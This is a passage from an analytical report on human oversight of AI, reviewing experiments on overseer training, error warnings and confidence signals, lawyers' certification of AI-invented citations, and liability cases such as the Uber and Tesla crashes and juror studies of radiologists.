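Knowing more about AI could also make people overconfident. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which some 500 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, about half of them using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did better but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates. Those with higher AI literacy overestimated themselves more. Most users asked ChatGPT only once per question and accepted its answer.

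If a course also made overseers overconfident, they could check less. But the researchers at Aalto University didn't train anyone. They found a correlation between AI literacy and overconfidence, and the university describes the more literate users as people who "considered themselves" so. People who rate their AI skills highly may also rate their test answers highly, with or without a course. Puppart and Aru's experiment did assign training at random, and trained pupils were about as confident in their answers as untrained ones. That is reassuring, but a four-minute text is a weak test, and it didn't come with a certificate, which could have raised pupils' confidence.

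The finding is a better argument against asking trainees to rate themselves, a common way to evaluate AI courses. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for example, people who trained by playing the part of a language model reported higher AI literacy than a control group (average scores of 55.2 and 51.4). The difference may reflect real learning, but among the French pupils, answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with scores on the science problems (r = 0.01). Clerc and colleagues caution that nobody had validated the questionnaire for that age group.

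People also find it hard to judge whether AI has made a particular decision better or worse. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 American medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. All the students received the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

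### How the experiments compare

The table covers the experiments that tested people on AI or automation errors after training. In the French experiment, "over-reliance" means accepting an incomplete prompt and "under-reliance" means rejecting a complete one.

| Study | Participants | Training | Comparison group | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time until test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | 20-hour course | Trained doctors with error-free advice | Errors cut scores by 14 points; effect of training unknown | – | – |
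| Puppart and Aru | 36 pupils | 4-minute text | Shorter text, random | No significant change (49% v 56%) | Rose (37% v 19%) | Minutes |
| Morrill and Noetel | University students | 5-minute text | – | Fell | Fell | – |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils | 2-hour workshop with practice | No workshop, assigned by class | Fell (52% v 67%) | No significant change (26% v 21%) | 2 days |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | 60 adults | Videos with tips against sycophancy | Videos with general tips, random | Chatbot copied users' errors less exactly; no gain in accuracy | – | Minutes |
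| He and colleagues | 234 online volunteers | 8 practice cases with feedback | 8 cases without feedback | No improvement | No improvement, possibly worse | Minutes |
| Bahner and colleagues | 24 volunteers | Experience of missed alarms | Told that failures might occur | Omission errors fell, commission errors did not | – | – |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 medical students | Lecture | None | 26 students did worse with AI; effect of lecture unknown | – | – |

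Results did not consistently improve with longer training. A five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake in one experiment, a four-minute text increased one of them in another, and the longest course had no untrained comparison group. Practice looks more promising than reading, but the main evidence is the French workshop, which had a weak design. The percentages aren't comparable between rows because the tasks were too different.

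None of the participants was overseeing AI on the job. The doctors came closest, but they were diagnosing written cases, with no risk of harming a patient and no pressure from others waiting to be seen. In the chatbot experiments that compared trained and untrained people, the longest gap between training and testing was two days. An employer that trains its staff once a year needs to know how they perform eleven months later. In the phishing and police research, some benefits faded within months.

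The high error rates in these experiments also make the results harder to apply elsewhere. The AI was wrong on half of the Estonian puzzles and a fifth of the hotel reviews, and flawed advice made up half of the cases for one group of doctors. An overseer of a good system might see one error in a hundred outputs, and staying alert for errors that rare is a different task. Several of the experiments also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so a course built on examples of obvious errors could go out of date quickly.

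A field trial would need a manageable number of cases. To test whether a course raises the share of AI errors that caseworkers catch from 40% to 50%, the trained and untrained groups would each have to review about 390 errors by the usual statistical standards. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, each group would have to review about 7,800 outputs. Ten caseworkers per group, each handling 40 cases a day, could do this in about 20 working days. In practice, the agency would need more caseworkers because some people are much better at catching errors than others. It would also have to repeat the test months later to see whether the benefit lasts.

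Testing the training would be expensive mainly because reviewers would have to establish the right answer in every case, including those where the caseworker and the AI agreed. They would have to review thousands of decisions carefully without knowing who had taken the course. Agencies that already audit a random sample of their decisions could do this at a modest extra cost, and any agency that trains its staff in batches could randomly choose who goes first, as the Louisville police did.

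## Do warnings to overseers, or declarations by them, prevent errors?

A warning costs much less than a course, and it can appear on the screen when the overseer has to decide. A law can also require the overseer to sign a declaration that she checked the AI's output. Several randomised experiments have tested warnings. There is less evidence on declarations, and most of it comes from lawyers.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

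Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which people played doctors diagnosing a made-up disease. Each participant looked at 60 pictures of tissue and judged whether dark or light cells were more common. For each picture, a simulated AI recommended a diagnosis. It was right on 50 pictures and wrong on the other 10, which were all of one type, such as those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

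In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged pictures of the type that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across the paper's subgroups.

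| Experiment | Participants | Information about AI errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 52 students | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 59 students | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | 100 online volunteers | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 98 online volunteers | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 81 online volunteers | General warning | 32% | 15% |
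| 3 | 84 online volunteers | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | 78 online volunteers | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that providers should state the error rate rather than the accuracy rate. That may be good advice, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group significantly outperformed only the group given no information, and only on the last five of the ten pictures the AI got wrong.

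The students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed it most, yet they estimated its error rate most accurately. Asked afterwards, they put the rate at 22%, while the other two groups put it at 27% and 35%. The true rate was 17%. Ignorance of the error rate therefore probably doesn't explain why they accepted bad recommendations.

The warnings did not seem to make people reject good recommendations, since warned and unwarned participants did about equally well on the pictures the AI got right. The Estonian pupils, by contrast, rejected more of ChatGPT's right answers after reading about its limits. But the pictures in this experiment were easy to judge. In earlier research, people working alone got at most 6% of them wrong. A warning therefore only had to make participants look at the picture, whereas a caseworker can look at a benefit score for a long time without seeing whether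 it is wrong.

The general warning cut errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, where the difference was not significant. Across both experiments, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning probably helps somewhat.

Even after reading the warning, people who used the AI in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who worked alone. The AI helped with some of the other pictures. Across all 60, people who used the AI got about 6% wrong, whether or not they had read the warning, while people who worked alone got about 3% wrong.

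Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning kept people from copying the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants did significantly worse at that stage than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. This evidence is weak because the difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% and 24%) was not significant.

### Labelling a result as AI-made

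In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that simply telling an overseer that a result came from an AI system can make her less careful rather than more.

Researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for about half of the teachers and 2 for the rest. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 had come from either a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

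When the original mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the average distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

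The label was a small part of the problem. The original mark was always 3 points off, and even teachers who attributed it to a colleague left nearly half of that error in place when the mark was too low and almost two-thirds when it was too high, although the right answer was practically in front of them. However, they were marking an imaginary pupil's work for a €0.50 donation to charity, and might take more care with their own pupils.

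Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. But they asked about the grader's competence only after teachers had chosen a mark, so some teachers may have answered in a way that justified their choice. Younger teachers and those confident with technology seemed to defer most to harsh AI marks, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

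In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Vicente and Matute's third experiment supports this claim, but her own experiment doesn't test it, because the teachers got no warning. The headline also overstates her result, since teachers deferred more to the AI than to humans only when its mark was too harsh. If caseworkers behave the same way, an AI label could make them slightly less likely to correct a wrongful refusal.

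### Signals about a single case

A general standing warning may make an overseer more suspicious or get her to look harder. But because it is the same for every output, it contains no evidence about which outputs are wrong, unlike a warning about a particular group of claimants. A signal that varies from case to case can provide that evidence.

Suppose again that an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 benefit decisions wrong, and that the overseer has time to check 125 decisions properly. If she knows only that 5% are wrong, she can do no better than choose at random, and the 125 will include about 6 errors. Now suppose a second system flags doubtful decisions in red, and that it flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It will flag 30 wrong decisions and 95 right ones, which is also 125. By checking those, she sees 30 errors instead of 6 for the same amount of work. (These numbers are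 invented.)

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's first trial, flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points.

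Qazi and colleagues planned to set the light's colour by asking three AI models to rate their confidence in each recommendation and averaging the ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 90%, 70% and 65% would average 75% and turn the light red.

This is the most encouraging result for any kind of warning, but the doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The score also covers all six cases, so by itself it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from using good advice better.

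The signal may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones. A model can often spot a mistake inserted into a good answer, but it may miss one it would have made itself. GPT-5.1 generated the recommendations and was also one of the three models that rated them. If all three models made the same mistake, the light would be green, and the doctor might check less carefully than she would have without the light.

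Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly found that people in an online fact-checking experiment tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. In the invented example, 20 of the 50 errors have no red flag. An overseer who stops looking at unflagged decisions will miss all 20, though she will still catch far more errors than if she chose decisions to check at random.

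### Displays that persuade without informing

Giving people more detail about a case helps them find errors only if the detail tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only that verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the AI's separate conclusions from the photos alone and from the technical details alone, or both.

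| | Verdict only | All the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Made the right decision | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra information made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The sensitivity measure d′, calculated from these percentages, is 0.31 for people who saw only the verdict and 0.38 for those who saw everything, so both groups were about equally bad at telling the AI's errors from its correct verdicts. People who saw everything made better decisions because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. They would have done better still, at 75% correct, by accepting every verdict.

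Mishra and colleagues found that the separate verdicts on photos and details swayed people only when the two agreed. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, but they did not treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. Neither agreement nor disagreement was a useful clue, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations. In many real systems, verdicts are probably more reliable when the two agree, so following agreement may be a sensible habit that this experiment happened to penalise. A provider can check whether agreement predicts accuracy in its own system before showing overseers the separate verdicts.

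### Lawyers who must declare that they checked

Lawyers who use AI for legal research are overseers too, because chatbots sometimes invent court decisions and a lawyer is supposed to confirm that each decision is real before citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) traces the problem to *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile case, in which a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in June 2023 for citing decisions that did not exist.

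Some American judges responded by requiring declarations. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, required them to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified their citations. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules, so that filings must now include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

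When a lawyer signs a filing in an American federal court, she already certifies under the court's rules that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, so these declarations mainly remind her to check just before she files. The phishing experiments suggest that a well-timed reminder can help, but a lawyer who pastes the same sentence into every filing will probably stop noticing it.

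Declaring AI use has a different purpose from certifying the citations. It could help a judge see which filings need a closer look, much like a red flag on a doubtful decision. But once most lawyers use AI, nearly every filing will carry the declaration, and it will be no more informative than a warning that is always shown. Lawyers also have a reason to leave the declaration out if they expect it to bring extra scrutiny.

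A certificate about citations stays useful no matter how many lawyers use AI, because anyone can test it by looking up the cases. Its value depends on what it requires the lawyer to check. UNC Law Library distinguishes among invented cases, invented quotations, and real cases that a filing misrepresents. A lawyer who confirms only that each case exists will catch only the first kind of error, and she has to read the cases to catch the other two.

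### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Lee's separate British list, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

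It is tempting to conclude that certification has failed, but a rising total can't show that. The use of AI has grown quickly, and courts and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting invented cases. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year, 2% contain invented citations, and courts notice a quarter of those. The database gains 50 cases. Two years later, lawyers file 100,000 such documents, only 0.5% contain invented citations, and courts notice half. The database gains 250 cases, five times as many, although each document is now four times less likely to contain an invented citation. (These numbers are also made up.)

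The count has been falling recently. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in a little under eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, neither the fall nor the earlier rise is evidence of whether certification works.

Some of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin adds missing cases to the database. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if he sorts them by the date of the decision. That is about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so he has apparently kept finding older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

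The total also varies by source. In early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases. UNC Law Library found that Lexis, a legal research service, had put a warning about unverified citations on 889, and its rival Westlaw on 797. These counts leave out invented citations that nobody noticed, or that a court handled without mentioning them in a decision.

About 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves. Certification might help them less than it helps lawyers, because many have no legal training and may not know how to check a citation. A fair test of certification would therefore measure its effect on lawyers separately.

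A better study would measure the share of filings with invented citations instead of the number of cases that reach a database. American federal courts often assign cases to judges at random, and judges in the same court may have different rules on AI. Researchers could run an automated citation checker over all the filings in such a court, then compare the results for judges who require a certificate with those for judges who don't. Lawyers who learned to check their citations for one judge might do so for the others, which would hide part of the benefit. The comparison would still be much better evidence than case totals, and would take much less work than finding the right answer to thousands of benefit claims.

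### Penalties and training

A declaration might also work by making lawyers afraid to sign it falsely, and courts have imposed some heavy penalties for invented citations. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's conduct, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). An Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, the most any Canadian court or tribunal had ordered over such citations, according to an expert in Law Times (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over AI use (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

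These penalties may deter lawyers who know they haven't checked their citations, but they do less to deter lawyers who have glanced at the citations and believe they are fine. These cases don't show whether penalties have made invented citations rarer, for the same reasons that the totals don't show whether certificates have done so.

Training did not stop some lawyers from misusing AI. Charlotin lists a Mississippi case from December 2025 in which a federal court disqualified the lawyers on one side, fined them and ordered an audit of all their past filings. The court identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI, even though the lawyers had attended training. Charlotin's database records only failures, so it leaves out trained lawyers who caught their errors and can't show how well the training works overall.

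Courts sometimes consider whether a lawyer had a real chance to check a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge fined two but not the third, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. He was in a similar position to a caseworker who must approve a decision without enough time to read the file.

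Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed a document with nonexistent quotations from real cases. After learning of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases said. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

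## Who is held liable when an overseer misses an error?

A court can fine a lawyer for an invented citation because she signed the filing. Liability is harder to assign when a radiologist and an AI system both miss bleeding in a patient's brain. The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital that uses the AI (the deployer) or the company that made it (the provider), and would have to prove something different against each. The radiologist's training and the provider's warnings to the hospital can affect all three claims.

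### How training and warnings become evidence

Claims against doctors are usually for negligence. A patient in the US or Germany must generally prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor would have done with the knowledge and resources available, so a doctor who misses a bleed is not automatically negligent.

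Suppose the hospital's AI course taught radiologists that the system often misses small bleeds and that they should read each scan before looking at the AI's result. This radiologist looked at the result first, saw "no bleed" and moved on. The patient's lawyer can use the course as evidence of what a careful radiologist does. The radiologist's attendance record suggests that she knew about the weakness, so she would struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. The AI's provider can produce its instructions to show that it gave a warning. If they told users never to rely on the AI alone, the provider can also argue that she misused the product.

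The lawyers can use the attendance record whether or not the course made her better at catching the AI's errors. The same evidence can also hurt the employer. If radiologists learned in the course to spend two minutes on each scan but the hospital's schedule allowed only one, the patient has a good argument against the hospital. A hospital that offered no training could face a claim that it gave the job to someone unprepared.

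The radiologist could also argue that competent colleagues often make the same mistake. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A court might still find the mistake careless, even if it is common.

An overseer may not have to pay damages even if a court finds her negligent. American employers are generally liable for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, so proof that a caseworker ignored her training would give her employer a reason to discipline her but would seldom free it from paying. Under German tort law, employers can avoid liability by proving that they chose and supervised the employee carefully. A training record is valuable evidence of that care, although a patient can often get around this defence by suing the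 hospital under the treatment contract. Doctors are more exposed than caseworkers because patients often sue them by name, but insurance usually covers the damages.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

American law gives some providers a further defence. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that makes a prescription drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. Courts reason that the doctor, who knows the patient and decides on the treatment, is in the best position to weigh the risk and explain it. If she doesn't pass the warning on, the patient may have a claim against her, but not against the company on that ground.

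The overseer of a diagnostic AI system would be the intermediary. A provider that had warned radiologists about small bleeds could argue that it didn't also have to warn patients. That argument would work even if the radiologist never read the warning, because it depends on whether the warning was adequate. In that case, disclosure to the overseer would protect the provider without preventing any errors.

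The doctrine has limits. It covers only claims about missing warnings, so a patient can still argue that the system's design was defective. A warning buried among dozens of others may be inadequate. Some courts have also made exceptions. In 1999, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that the doctrine did not fully protect a company that had advertised its product directly to patients.

The reasoning behind the doctrine also fits AI less well than drugs. A doctor who learns that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease can test her patient's kidneys, but an AI system's overall error rate doesn't tell her which scans to doubt. Courts may well apply the doctrine to AI devices that doctors use, but applying it to benefits caseworkers, who seldom have a doctor's independence or expertise, would be a much bigger step.

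### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person operating an automated system can bear the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control over what went wrong, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though the car part protects the people inside.

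One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

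Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under American certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Article 14 of the AI Act could have a similar effect, because a provider whose system has a working override button can say that the overseer should have used it.

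Elish doesn't think this happens in every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had months to trace the cause before the public heard about it. Elish also stresses that her article is about how people perceive blame, not legal liability. Court cases are needed to show whether the law follows those perceptions.

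The best-known case is from March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges. According to Elish, a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then described two software problems. The system had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode.

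Vasquez had been looking down, and police concluded that her phone was streaming a television show. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum, suspended its tests for months and sold its self-driving division in late 2020.

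In its 2019 final report, the NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation worked well. Uber banned phone use and recorded its drivers on camera, but managers rarely checked the footage. The company had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

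Elish's concept fits the criminal outcome, since only Vasquez, the overseer, was convicted. It fits her position less well, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had designed a job in which people predictably stop watching, and it could have learned from its footage that they did. Its phone ban did not keep her watching the road, but it made her carelessness much easier to prove.

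### A driver, a car maker and a jury

Seven years later, a Florida jury divided the blame differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

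In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the driver's error, not the car's design, had caused the crash (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). Tesla had long told drivers to stay alert, and Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, warning in 2015 that they must keep their hands on the wheel. The victims' lawyer countered that the name "Autopilot" itself misled people (Value The Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

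In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% for McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums Tesla must pay. McGee's share of the compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the victims' losses, can be calculated from these figures.

| | Share of fault | Share of compensatory damages | Punitive damages |
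|---|---|---|---|
| McGee (driver) | 67% | about $86 million | – |
| Tesla (maker) | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |

The jury gave most of the blame to the driver, McGee, but ordered the manufacturer to pay far more than the victims' total compensatory damages. McGee had already settled with the victims, so the $86 million only measures his share of responsibility, and he does not have to pay it.

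Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which also describes a brief in which business groups urge the court not to require car makers to add non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. They want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million.

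McGee was a customer using his own car, with no employer to train or supervise him. A jury might blame a trained, paid overseer more, or the company that was supposed to supervise her. But the verdict shows that a maker can warn users to pay attention and still owe large damages when one of them doesn't.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Real verdicts differ in too many ways to isolate the AI's effect, but an experiment can vary one fact at a time. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. They read about cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient was seriously harmed. The table shows the results for the case of a stroke patient with a brain bleed.

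| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and here is how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed each time, so the harm was the same, but the share of jurors who blamed him changed with the information about the AI. More jurors blamed him when he had rejected a correct AI result than when he had not used AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, no more jurors blamed him than when he had not used it.

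Bernstein thinks that people often treat AI as "magic", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. That explanation makes sense when the doctor and the AI disagreed, but it fits the fall from 50% to 33% less well, because there they agreed. If an AI system's negative results are rarely wrong, jurors may instead conclude that a bleed it missed was unusually hard to see.

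These verdicts give a radiologist a reason to defer to the AI whenever it flags something. Suppose she cares only about lawsuits and orders a second scan if the chance of a bleed is at least 4% (an invented figure). If rejecting a correct flag makes her about a third more likely to lose in court, her threshold should fall to about 3%, assuming patients are just as likely to sue and win the same damages. She will then order more scans. Most of the extra scans will find nothing, but some will find real bleeds, so defensive behaviour isn't always bad for patients. However, her judgement will count for less when the AI is wrong.

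AI may also strengthen hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a past event was easier to foresee than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and struggle to excuse an expert who didn't. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the image. A patient's lawyer could show the jury the mark that the radiologist dismissed.

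In a follow-up study, how the radiologist used the AI affected the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 participants again read about a missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist examined the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, he examined it on his own first and then again with the AI's result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found him at fault when he examined the scan once, compared with 53% when he examined it twice.

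Reading the scan first may also help radiologists catch errors, but this study couldn't test that because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. It shows only that a hospital could reduce its radiologists' legal risk by having them read scans twice, even if the second reading found nothing. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether two readings would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

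Jurors may not be alone in favouring doctors who follow AI. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where a cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. In the case, an AI system had recommended either a standard or non-standard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

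| Dose the patient got | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient got. The German results point the same way but are less consistent. German doctors penalised a colleague significantly for rejecting the advice only if that led to a non-standard dose, and German adults only if it led to a standard one. The American results replicate those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which reported the first version of this experiment, with 2,000 American adults.

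The effects are modest, and participants on average rated even the least popular decision above the middle of the reasonableness scale. The percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts, because participants read a short text alone, without hearing rival experts or arguing with other jurors, and because many real claims settle before a jury decides them. But the American results consistently show, across several samples, that a doctor who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong takes a legal risk. A law that requires overseers to stay alert to automation bias therefore works against the incentive that liability gives them.

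### Suing the provider in Europe

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI. Courts could have ordered providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission doubted that governments would agree on the proposal and formally withdrew it in October 2025.

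Overseers and the people harmed by their mistakes may have lost little without the proposal. The think tank cep pointed out that it excluded claims in which an AI system had only provided information for a decision. That would probably have ruled out many cases in which an overseer makes the final decision, such as when a caseworker approves a wrong score.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will make a larger difference. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. National parliaments must first write the directive into their own law, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*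 describes uneven progress in 2026.

Victims will also find it easier to get evidence and prove a defect. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to hand over relevant material, which could include its own tests of how often the AI misses bleeds. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. It must also presume a defect if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The provider may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

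Article 14 of the AI Act could become one of those safety rules. A patient might then argue that a system was defective because radiologists had no workable way to reject its output. But Article 14 won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

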